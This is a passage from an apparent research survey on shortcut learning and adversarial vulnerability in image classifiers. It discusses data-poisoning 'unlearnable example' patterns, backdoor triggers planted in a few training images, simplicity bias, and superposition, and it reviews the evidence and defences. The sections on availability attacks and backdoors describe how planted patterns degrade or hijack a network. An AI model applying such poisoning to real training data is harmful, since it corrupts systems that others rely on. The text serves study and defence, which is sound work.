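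### Patterns that a linear model can separate

Other methods of making such patterns search for perturbations that leave the network with almost no training loss, or for perturbations that raise its loss on ordinary pictures. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for what these perturbations have in common. They trained a linear model on the perturbations alone, giving each one its picture's label. A linear model computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If it can label every perturbation correctly, the perturbations are *linearly separable*.

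The table gives the share of perturbations that the linear model fitted, then how accurately a deep network trained on the altered pictures classified ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Added to the training pictures | Fitted by a linear model | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 94.69% |
| DeepConfuse (raises the loss on ordinary pictures) | 100% | 28.77% |
| NTGA (the same aim, by another approximation) | 100% | 33.29% |
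| Error-minimizing noise (lowers the training loss) | 100% | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples | 91.5% | 6.25% |
| Synthetic patterns | Separable by design | 13.54% |

The same kind of model fitted only 49.9% of the unaltered photographs, so the perturbations are much easier to learn than any cue in the photographs themselves.

The synthetic patterns in the last row test whether separability is the cause. Yu and colleagues drew them at random, without using any picture or trained network, so that a linear model could tell the classes apart. The patterns worked about as well as the elaborate methods, including on other datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%. Their effect cannot come from natural non-robust features, because they contain no signs of any natural class.

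The linear model was given the perturbations alone, while the network is given them mixed with visible content, and this difference could still matter. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) partly addresses this by proving that, for certain kinds of pattern, the altered images themselves become linearly separable when the perturbation budget or the number of pixels is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 was enough.

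In a comparison between two papers, random noise lowered accuracy much more when it was linked to the class. The noise that Fowl and colleagues added was unrelated to the class, and it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave all the pictures of a class the same random noise, within the limit Fowl and colleagues used, and accuracy fell from 94.37% to 10.03%. When Yu and colleagues added their patterns to only one class of CIFAR-10, the network recognised 2.7% of the ordinary test pictures of that class and 94.7% of the others.

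Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for the effect, but one of their tests qualifies this. They normally built the patterns from small uniform patches. When they let the values vary freely from pixel to pixel, the network's test accuracy stayed high, apparently because the random crops and flips used in training disrupted the pattern. A pattern therefore also has to survive the random changes made to the images during training.

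### Simple but not linear

Separability is not necessary either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested *autoregressive* patterns, in which each value depends on its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of these patterns, compared with 53.88% of unaltered pictures. Yet a network trained on pictures with the patterns added scored only 13.77% on ordinary pictures. A two-layer convolutional network, which detects the same local arrangements anywhere in a picture, can tell these patterns apart, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective patterns are simple but not necessarily linearly separable. This explanation fits the evidence better but is less exact, because what counts as simple depends on the network's design.

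Some newer evidence supports the linear account. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) chose their patterns using only a linear model, and the patterns lowered a deep network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%. They also found that training on unlearnable data makes deep networks behave more like linear models, even when the method that produced the patterns was not designed to do this. They suggest that this linearity is why such data work. But learning a linear cue will itself make a network behave more linearly, so the change could just as well be a result of the shortcut.

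Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) lists linear separability, overfitting, non-robust features and the sensitivity of convolutional layers to autoregressive patterns, and adds an explanation based on how the loss varies with the network's weights. The meaning of "shortcut" is also unsettled. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, reserves the word for patterns that researchers construct without gradients, which would exclude the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues. Although this definition separates patterns by how researchers make them, both kinds lead a network to a shortcut in the usual sense.

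### How much of the content does the network still learn?

A network trained on unlearnable data can learn useful features of the visible content even when its test accuracy is low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze networks trained on such data and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 unaltered pictures. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy this way. Networks trained on adversarial examples reached 69.99%, and those trained with one noise pattern per class reached 66.79%, although the latter learned useful features early and later lost them. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Networks trained with one error-minimizing pattern per class reached 34.09%, no better than random weights.

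Networks that have already learned to recognise objects rely less on added patterns. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and continued training them on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks reached 61.82% accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training with error-minimizing noise and 54.20% with linearly separable synthetic patterns, compared with 84.10% when the training pictures were unaltered. In tests by Yu and colleagues, networks trained from scratch scored below 20% with both types of pattern. The resistance gradually disappeared as Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones. However, a new kind of pattern designed for pretrained networks reduced accuracy to 14.40%.

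The pattern also has to be in nearly every training picture. When Yu and colleagues added synthetic patterns to 80% of the pictures, the network scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when it was trained on only the other 20%. It learned the content from the unaltered pictures and gained almost nothing from the rest. Liu and colleagues describe this as a general property of unlearnable examples.

Adversarial training removes most of these shortcuts, as expected for cues that fit inside the perturbation budget. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, it raised accuracy to 85.32% on the adversarial examples and 86.36% on the noise with one pattern per class, close to the 87.16% it gave on unaltered pictures. It failed on a set whose cue lay outside the budget. In that set, a single pixel, the same one throughout a class, could change by any amount, and the network scored 11.77%.

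Even a cue inside the budget can defeat adversarial training if it reinforces a fragile feature that is already there. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, prove this for a simple model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One robust feature has an average of $y$, and many fragile ones have an average of $\eta y$, with $\eta$ much smaller than 1. Someone now shifts every feature in the training data by ε:

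- If the shift goes against the label, the fragile features average $(\eta-\varepsilon)y$. As long as ε is at least $\eta/2$, adversarial training with budget ε can cancel what is left of them, and the classifier ignores them.
- If the shift goes with the label, they average $(\eta+\varepsilon)y$. The attack inside the training loop takes away ε and leaves $\eta y$, exactly as in the original data. The classifier uses the fragile features as if it had never had adversarial training.

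A budget of $\varepsilon+\eta$ solves the problem in this model, and Tao and colleagues prove that $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data. In the second case, the planted pattern protects a natural fragile feature from the training that should have removed it, rather than misleading the classifier about ordinary pictures.

### A few pictures can be enough

A pattern must appear in almost all training pictures before a network relies on it instead of the content, but the network can learn to respond to it from far fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of training pictures from one class. They then added it to test pictures and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than 0.1. With their strongest pattern, three marked pictures among 50,000 or more produced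 a clear increase in all six combinations of dataset and class tested. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. Further training without the marked pictures did not remove the network's response to the pattern.

Their strongest pattern was random noise over the full range of brightness, which anyone would notice, so this experiment tests how rare a cue can be, not how faint. They also tested natural cues with photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as autumn or water. They removed every training picture with a given setting, then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back only ten pictures, less than 0.02% of the training set, made the network misclassify significantly more objects from other classes as that class when they appeared in the setting.

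Yang and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the problem, the effect appears abruptly as soon as any examples carry the pattern, if the pattern is strong relative to the ordinary variation in its direction. A similar ratio makes thin directions informative in the model with two clouds of points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that some adversarial examples may come from rare correlations of this kind. An attacker would then be finding a pattern that the network learned from a few training pictures. They did not test this idea, and they cite a finding that making a network more robust to adversarial examples can make it *more* vulnerable to patterns planted in a small part of its training data, which is evidence against a general version of the idea. Some of the earliest adversarial examples also transferred to networks trained on the other half of the data, which rare correlations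 would not easily explain, because a coincidence in three pictures would rarely occur in both halves. Rare correlations seem more likely to explain adversarial examples that do not transfer, but the ones made by Nakkiran's method failed to fool even networks trained on the same pictures, which would presumably have learned the same coincidences.

Availability attacks, which add imperceptible patterns to training data, closely resemble *backdoor attacks*. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, in a few training pictures and gives them all the same label. The network then behaves normally until the trigger appears, when it answers with that label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as a spurious feature added by an adversary. The patterns in an availability attack are fainter and usually cover the whole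 training set, and the network fails when they are missing rather than when they are present.

### Planted cues and natural ones

Networks may have backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which acts as a trigger for networks trained on ImageNet. It argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there.

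The argument about triggers concerns only the training data, so it does not show that natural fragile patterns are shortcuts too. Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the data the network is given later. In the experiments with planted patterns, the researchers decided that in advance. They made the pattern predict the training labels and left it out of the test pictures, so any network that relied on it was bound to fail. Networks did rely on the pattern, even when it was invisible and the picture showed a perfectly recognisable frog, so a cue does not have to be visible to crowd out the content.

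Natural fragile patterns need not disappear in the same way, as the results on CIFAR-10.1 indicate. They are also unlikely to be as clean a cue as planted patterns, since a linear model fits nearly all the examples for most types of planted pattern but only about half of the original photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise during data collection, and puts deliberate tampering in the second group. A compression trace that one source leaves on its pictures of horses is much like a planted pattern, and would disappear if the pictures came from a different source. An attacker can alter the fine texture of a horse's coat just as easily, but that texture would still be present in pictures from other sources.

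## Can a preference for simple features explain both?

When someone plants a faint, easily learned pattern in nearly every training picture, a network tends to learn the pattern and neglect the visible object. Many researchers suspect that something similar happens with ordinary data. Networks trained by gradient descent seem to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect the others, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. This bias could cause both shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability. A network that relies on one simple cue, such as grass for cows, will fail wherever the cue is missing, and an attacker needs to disturb only that cue.

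### Data with a known simplest feature

Features in photographs are hard to rank by simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using constructed data in which each input number is a separate feature of known complexity. On a *linear* feature, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates them. On a *slab* feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands along the line. Five bands require four thresholds and seven require six. A feature that needs more thresholds is more complex.

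One of their datasets has a single linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which is enough to classify every example correctly. A second has one five-band feature and 49 seven-band ones. A third places a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by scrambling some of them, replacing their values in each test example with those from another example picked at random. This removes any link between those features and the label. They measured performance by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 if the classes are equally common.

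| Data | Simplest feature | AUC with the simplest feature scrambled | AUC with all the others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 five-band | Linear | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band, 49 seven-band | Five-band | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit above photograph | Digit | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. They could learn the others, since one of the same networks classified the photographs correctly 95.4% of the time when there were no digits. The preference persisted even when the simplest feature was the least accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to a linear feature so that it could be right at most 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-band features that were always right. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, but the best accuracies were only 94% to 95% and came entirely from the linear feature.

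These networks were also easy to attack. Shah and colleagues looked for a *universal* perturbation, a single small change that fools a network on most inputs. For networks trained on the first dataset, 99.6% of the perturbation's ℓ2 budget went to the linear feature. For those trained on the joined pictures, 99.3% went to the digit. Three different kinds of network trained on the first dataset had almost the same universal perturbation, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. A classifier that averaged all 50 features would be much harder to fool, because the attacker would have to disturb many of them at once.

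However, the linear feature is not especially fragile. The average example lies 0.55 from its threshold, while no example lies more than 0.34 from the nearest threshold of a five-band feature. A network that relied on a single complex feature would therefore have been even easier to attack. The networks were brittle because they used one feature when 50 were available, and the preference for simple features only affected which one they used.

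Two standard remedies did not remove the bias. One, averaging the answers of several networks, helped when all the features were equally simple, because different networks happened to learn different features. In that case, ten networks scored about 20 percentage points higher than one. When one feature was simpler but noisy, averaging did not help, because every network learned that feature and made the same mistakes.

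Adversarial training on the joined pictures raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. (They cite an accuracy of about 50% with the photographs scrambled, but this supports their claim only if the digits were scrambled instead, so the label is probably a slip.) They count the result as a failure because a network that used both halves could be more robust still. But adversarial training almost removed the brittleness without changing the reliance on the simplest feature, so relying on one simple feature doesn't have to make a network brittle. Brittleness also depends on how the network detects that feature.

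### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. This can explain why a network stops at one feature. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the network's remaining error, so once one feature is enough to get the training examples right, little error is left for learning another.

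Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, feature A is always $3y$, and feature B is always $y$. A classifier computes the score $w_A A+w_B B$, with both weights starting at zero, and $m$ is the score multiplied by $y$, so a positive $m$ means a correct answer. The usual loss for classification is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Each step of gradient descent then raises $w_A$ by $3g$ and $w_B$ by $g$, times the step size, where

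$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

$g$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 by the time $m$ reaches 5. If B is the only feature, its weight reaches 4.57 after 100 units of training (the number of steps times the step size). If A is also present, B's weight reaches only 0.69 in the same time, and A contributes 6.2 of the total score of 6.9. When A is removed at test time, the classifier trained on B alone gives the correct label a probability of 99%, while the one trained on both gives it 67%. If A points to the wrong class, the second classifier gets the answer wrong.

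*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights. When two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates the harm with two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. If the crescents are just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, a network learns a nearly straight boundary that passes very close to the points, although a curved boundary would stay much further away.

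*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general theorem. Suppose that the features vary independently within each class, and that only one of them can separate the classes with a single threshold. Suppose also that at least one other feature could classify everything correctly with a more complicated rule. Then an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, ends up using only the single-threshold feature, however many others there are. The proof also requires some technical conditions and a starting point from which the network can learn new features.

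Morwani and colleagues tested a related property on real photographs, including birds on land and water backgrounds. Their networks' answers depended on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions held enough information to train another accurate network.

The theorem shows less about brittleness than it seems to. It assumes that the classes are at least 2 apart on the simple feature and at most 1 apart on each of the others, so the simple feature is the hardest one to reverse. A classifier that combined many features could be more robust, but the weakness comes from using too few features, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

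### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

Another group of theorems shows that gradient descent can favour a fragile classifier even when no feature is missing. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. A class can contain many clusters; the class "animal", for example, might contain cats, frogs and horses. They assume that the cluster centres lie $\sqrt d$ from the origin and nearly at right angles to one another, that the noise around each centre is limited, and that $k$ is not too large relative to $d$.

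A robust network for this problem is easy to build by hand. It has one hidden unit per cluster, which switches on only for points in that cluster, so an attacker has only one active unit to work against. Frei and colleagues prove that changing such a network's answer nearly always takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

Gradient descent finds something else. In the limit of very small steps, once a network with one hidden layer has fitted the training data well enough, it converges towards a solution that classifies new points accurately but changes its answer under a perturbation of length at most of order

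$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}},$$

where $c$ is the share of the clusters that belong to the smaller class. The same perturbation, with its sign set by the class, works for nearly every input and for every network that training of this kind could produce. It is therefore universal and it transfers. Making the network wider does not help.

A linear classifier shows where the factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from. Let its weights be $w=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. If the centres are exactly at right angles, each gets the correct score of +1 or −1. But $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/d}$ because it contains all $k$ centres, so moving a point with a score of +1 by $\sqrt{d/k}$ against $w$ brings its score to zero. The attacker adds a little of every centre from the other class and subtracts a little of every centre from the point's own class, and the effects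 on the score add up.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow gradient descent step by step in a similar problem and find that trained networks behave much like this linear classifier. They assume centres exactly at right angles, very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. Each hidden unit then learns roughly the average of all the cluster centres in its class. Perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ make the network misclassify nearly every input, although a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ exists. The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which would mean billions of dimensions for ten clusters. The units still learned averages in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so averaging probably doesn't require such a large $d$.

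Their remedy is to label each training example with its cluster instead of just its class. Gradient descent then learns the clusters separately, and the network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Li and colleagues point out that the finer labels do not guarantee this result, since fragile networks can fit them too. So the same training method leads to a fragile solution with coarse labels and a robust one with fine labels. When they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, a network trained on the original ten labels was more robust at the two-class task than one trained on the merged labels.

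This can only be part of the explanation for photographs. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and are still easy to fool. In the theory, the necessary perturbation shrinks only by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, which is roughly 3 for ten clusters. A hundredfold reduction would take about 10,000 clusters.

The theorems also don't involve shortcuts, because every cluster centre is a legitimate sign of its class and the fragile network relies on all of them. The networks in the experiments of Shah and colleagues were brittle because they used too few features, while the networks in the theorems are brittle because they respond to all the features at once. Gradient descent prefers a boundary that is close to flat in both cases, so "simplicity bias" is a fair name for both. But only a network that neglects features would be expected to fail when one feature stops predicting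 the label.

### Simple cues that are hard to disturb

In the example with features A and B, the classifier gets nine tenths of its score from A and fails if A changes sign. It is still as robust as any classifier for that problem can be, because its boundary is about 3.2 from each of the two class points, (3, 1) and (−3, −1), which is half the distance between them. Gradient starvation has produced a shortcut here without avoidable brittleness, because the classifier relies mostly on the stronger feature, which is harder to reverse.

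*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of strength directly. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, a feature is more available when it has a larger amplitude or when fewer layers of computation hide it. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks preferred the more available one. When one feature had 64 times the amplitude of the other, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

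Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplitude and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in units of the noise. Availability can therefore make up for poor predictivity. By the same measure, linear models have no bias. (The linear classifier in the example with A and B became lopsided because both features were always right, so it made no errors that could correct it.) In networks with one hidden layer, the effect on this measure is so slight that it first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem shows that a bias exists but not that it is large.

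An attacker reversing a feature must change the input in proportion to the feature's amplitude, so a cue with 64 times the amplitude takes a perturbation about 64 times as large. The preference that Hermann and colleagues describe draws networks towards cues that small perturbations can hardly change.

The same seems to be true of backgrounds in photographs. When the researchers trained a network on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better guide. When they shrank the backgrounds in photographs of birds or removed their colour, the network became better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings. Networks use the background as a shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture, and its size usually also makes it hard to change without people noticing.

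In the earlier example, a small perturbation can reverse the faint texture *n* but not the large background *s*. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of thresholds it needs. Both features need one, so they count as equally simple despite this difference.

Shortcuts are not always the simplest option either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to write down and is wrong on 5% of pictures, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the complex rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,100 pictures. More data can therefore move a learner from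 a crude shortcut to the intended feature. But if the complex rule relies on an unreliable feature of the surroundings, more data leads the learner to that feature instead, and Marty and colleagues find that limiting the data can then protect against this.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on the bird photographs, the network learned one shortcut faster than the correct labels and another more slowly. The paper's measure of availability missed the slower shortcut. The measure also rose when a shortcut predicted the labels better, so availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in real data.

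### Are the fragile patterns in photographs simple?

The artificial examples do not show what the fragile patterns in real photographs are like. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two possibilities. A fragile pattern could be an artifact of the dataset, unrelated to the visible object, or a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call the second kind of pattern *entangled* with the robust feature.

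To tell these apart, they trained networks on pictures with wrong-looking labels, so that the networks would learn fragile patterns. They then tested the networks on "robustified" pictures, which an adversarially trained network had filtered, supposedly leaving only robust features. If the fragile patterns were separate artifacts, the filter should have removed them and left the networks nothing to recognise. The table gives the accuracy on correct labels, with ranges covering filters of different strengths. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine-class version of ImageNet.

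| Pictures | Target labels in training | Ordinary test pictures | Robustified test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | Random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | Deterministic | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

Random targets let some robust information leak into training, so the deterministic rows are better evidence. Accuracy in those rows is clearly above chance on ImageNet and barely above it on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues conclude that many fragile features respond to parts of visible patterns. But Crawford and colleagues later found that this kind of filtering fails to remove some non-robust features, and those could produce the same result without any entanglement.

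If the conclusion is right, many fragile features are part of the object itself, not spurious cues like grass. Springer and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias and gradient starvation might explain why a network would use a dog's nose and neglect the rest of the dog. If small details are easy to learn and already give the right answer, the network has little error left to reduce by learning the whole shape. This is plausible, but they did not measure how simple the fragile features are. A linear model can fit most adversarial perturbations on their own, which is some evidence that the patterns are simple.

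Springer and colleagues' results on transfer fit the theory less well. Shah and colleagues explain transfer by saying that the same features are simple for different networks. Springer and colleagues built attacks on networks with different amounts of adversarial training, then tested them on other networks trained in the ordinary way. The attacks transferred best when the first network had a little adversarial training, and by a wide margin when they aimed for a particular wrong answer. This suggests that the features different networks share most are somewhat sturdier than the most fragile ones. If networks share features because those features are simple, then the simplest features are not the most fragile.

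### What happens when the preference is weaker?

A better way to test for a common cause is to change that cause and see whether both failures change. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty for large outputs to the training loss. In their theory, the penalty stops a strong feature from using up the training signal for weaker ones. The table gives accuracy without and with the penalty.

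| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked with PGD | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked with PGD | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Digits whose colour usually points to the wrong class | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, on the worst group (blond men) | 40.35% | 83.24% |

This is the best evidence that the two failures share a cause, since one change aimed at that cause reduced both. The digit result also shows that the method works by getting the network to learn the shapes as well as the colour shortcut. Given only colour, the network did as badly as the ordinary one, but when both were present, the shapes usually outweighed the colour.

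Each half of the evidence has a weakness, though. The robustness figures come from PGD alone, and a single attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. For the digits, the researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, and for the portraits they used a modified penalty with four adjustable settings. These digit and portrait results show what the method can do with good tuning, and someone who didn't know about the shortcut in advance couldn't expect to do as well.

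*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports contrary evidence from experiments that varied how strongly image classifiers favour simple functions. As the models became more complex, they tended to become more robust to most gradient-based attacks, but their accuracy under distribution shift did not follow that pattern. A stronger preference for simplicity could instead help against an attack that uses only the model's output scores. The added complexity may therefore have made the gradient harder to follow without making the models much safer. If the improvement in robustness is real, a preference for simplicity contributes to adversarial vulnerability, but weakening it does not reliably improve accuracy under distribution shift.

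## Does superposition explain brittleness, and does it reach shortcuts?

Besides a preference for simple features, the other main candidate for a common cause is *superposition*, which concerns how a network stores features rather than which ones it learns. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and a network may need far more features than the list has entries, or dimensions. A language model, for instance, can name many more places than any of its layers has dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that this might make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

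### How features interfere

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and has to hold $N$ features. Feature $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has its own direction $w_i$, a list of $m$ numbers with length 1. The layer holds the sum $h=\sum_i f_i w_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer measures how far $h$ extends in the direction $w_j$:

$$w_j\cdot h \;=\; f_j+\sum_{i\neq j} f_i\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

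The sum on the right is *interference*, the unwanted change in one feature's reading when features that overlap with it are active. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer can have at most $m$ such directions.

Networks can tolerate interference because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with two features that share a single dimension. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, and each reading passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When only one feature is present, the other's reading is negative and becomes zero, so both readings are right. They are wrong only when both features are present, which rarely happens if each feature is rare.

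An attacker can produce such coincidences on purpose. Suppose 400 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and each is present at strength 1 in one picture out of 200. A typical picture contains about two of them, which together add about 0.2 to the target's reading, so subtracting a threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all the interference. If an attacker nudges all 400 up by 0.05, the perturbation has length $\sqrt{400\times0.05^2}=1$ and raises the reading by $400\times0.05\times0.1=2$. A perturbation of the same length applied to the target's own input raises it by only 1. If each of the 400 nudges were randomly up or down, the reading would typically move by about 0.1.

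Small changes to many features add up in the same way as small changes to many pixels. For $N$ features with random directions in $m$ dimensions, an attacker with a budget of ε can move a reading by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/m}$ through the other features alone. The example corresponds to 400 features in 100 dimensions. Choosing the directions carefully helps only a little, because for any set of directions, the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others add up to at least $N/m-1$ on average. But the calculation assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately. In a photograph, the attacker controls only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of feature changes are possible.

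### Changing one and watching the other

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial network. According to Shi and colleagues, it became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, under perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their network has to copy 100 numbers, its features, through a layer of 20 dimensions:

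$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b),$$

where $W$ has one column for each feature and $b$ holds the thresholds. There are no labels to get wrong, so vulnerability here means how much a perturbation increases the copying error, compared with a network that has no superposition.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature is always present, the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. As features become rarer, it represents more. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs, as in the example with +1 and −1.

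They then reversed the experiment by training networks adversarially on the same data. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. When one network of each kind was compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

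Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features and then has fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying them by 6, and 70 weak by multiplying them by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. The ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

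The result connects superposition with the feature account, but the design made it likely. The perturbation budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker therefore had several times the budget needed to erase any weak feature. "Non-robust" also just means weak here, because a copying task has no label for a feature to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

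### Predicting an attack from the arrangement

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task that does have labels. The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer than $k$ dimensions. Adding up the groups again after an attack always shows whether the correct answer has changed or only the network's.

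In the simplest version the network is linear. A matrix $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer, and the score of class $c$ is the reading in a direction $w_c$. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class $b$ over class $a$ by $(w_b-w_a)\cdot W_e\delta$. For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

The trained networks stored the evidence for each class in nearly the same direction they used to read it. The best attack therefore changes the numbers in group $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_b-w_a)$, which can be far from zero even when $c$ is neither the original class nor the target.

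An example with three classes in two dimensions shows this. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has the direction (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn a 1 into a 2. If class 3 points halfway between them, its overlap with $w_2-w_1$ is zero and the attacker leaves group 3 unchanged. If class 3 points along (1, −1), the overlap is strongly negative and the attacker lowers every number in group 3, which would seem inexplicable to someone who saw only the perturbation.

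Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. PGD's attacks should closely match the formula with or without superposition, because PGD searches for the best attack and the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form.

Their other tests are more informative. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between other classes left its group unchanged. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack. The number of classes is in brackets.

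| Classes per dimension | Layer with 2 dimensions | Layer with 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2) | 92.0% (5) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4) | 87.2% (10) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6) | 59.0% (15) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8) | 33.5% (20) |

Adding classes also narrows the gap between the top class scores, which could explain part of the fall in each column. But eight classes in two dimensions did far worse than ten classes in five, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation.

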